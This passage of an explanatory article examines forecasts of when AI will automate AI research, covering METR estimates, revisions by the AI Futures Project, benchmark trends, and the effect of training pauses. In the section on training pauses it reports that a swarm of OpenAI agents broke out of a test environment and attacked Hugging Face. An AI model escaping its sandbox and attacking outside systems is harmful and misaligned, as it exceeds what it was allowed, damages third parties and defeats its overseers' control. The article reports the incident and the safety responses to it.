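| 4–8 hours | 13 | 35 |

In October the agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that staff may have given the agents different tasks in the meantime, which could affect the results.

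The averages also combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor training runs, but only 29 per cent of requests to build environments for training and testing models, and 25 per cent of requests to write code for running finished models. If a company needs all these kinds of work to make a better model, the date of full automation depends most on the kind that agents get good at last.

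### Why dates moved closer in November

In August, Lifland and colleagues began using another method, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They measure the extra speed and estimate how quickly it doubles. If engineers work twice as fast with AI, the extra speed is 1. After one doubling it is 2, so they work three times as fast, and after two more it is 8, so they work nine times as fast. The forecasters extend this trend until it reaches the speed-up they would expect from an automated coder. This avoids choosing a target task length but requires choosing a target speed-up, and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

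METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled had a much larger effect. Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to calculate that AI's contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by members of the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

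Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's ratings of its own research. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz himself, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

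A revision this large is hard to justify from METR's public evidence alone. If Anthropic's true speed-up is at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution is far less remarkable. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's improvement came from catching up with the best models elsewhere. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. However, METR saw confidential evidence that the economists did not.

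In a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Clark's forecast depends on how much this limitation matters. He thinks AI could already automate much or perhaps all of AI engineering, and that most progress doesn't need radical new ideas. Part of his evidence is CORE-Bench, a test in which agents have to reproduce published results from the original code. The best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where agents have to improve small language models by further training, the best systems in April 2026 scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions made by human experts.

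### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the numerical measures in the *AI 2027* scenario was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75 per cent in July. Progress can be behind the scenario on these measures and ahead of it in how much AI speeds up research, but the two results give quite different impressions of how good the forecast was.

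The group's own forecasts have also moved in both directions. *AI 2027* had AI fully automating coding in 2027. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029, and in April he moved it to mid-2028. In November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Changes of this size within a year suggest that the next one could be just as large.

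The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's Pachocki predicted AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced that month that it had reached this first goal, but its definition of an intern doesn't require a particular success rate, so outsiders can't check the claim. OpenAI will presumably also decide whether it has met the March 2028 target.

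Altman predicted in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems that can figure out novel insights. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 makes this correct on any ordinary reading. *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică* reports that OpenAI also released a result in the autumn suggesting that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Computer scientists generally believe this hypothesis, which says that certain problems have no fast solution, and they still have to confirm the result. Altman did not say how important the insights would be or which fields they would be in. His prediction would look weaker if "insights" meant explanations that help scientists understand related cases, because agents were still much worse than people at producing these in October.

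Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it reasonable to expect AI to do tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. This forecast is hard to check because 100 hours is more than six times the longest horizon METR considered reliable in May.

### What the training pauses change

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

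Research on other models continued during the pause. In August OpenAI imposed further restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on models of this class fell by 59.2 per cent. The computing power used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. Experiments on a weaker model may be less valuable, but researchers can still learn from them.

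OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The models behind METR's estimate for Anthropic finished training between July and October, so progress was rapid even during the industry's most turbulent months for safety.

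Short pauses therefore have little effect on forecasts that are uncertain by years. A six-month halt to all progress would move the August 2028 date in the worked example to February 2029. Six months at half speed would move it to November 2028. A lasting slowdown would matter much more because it would lengthen the doubling time.

Kahn reports that Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on safety standards. He also expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are that they can monitor their models. OpenAI's staff spent 77 per cent more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because existing researchers moved from other work. Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models,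 supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

A deliberate slowdown would affect some forecasts more than others. Lifland and colleagues' date of 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown. Clark's forecast is about whether AI will be able to build its successor without people, and a company with such a system could still choose to keep people in charge. OpenAI says that its reports should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, and that it doesn't yet know how to do that safely.
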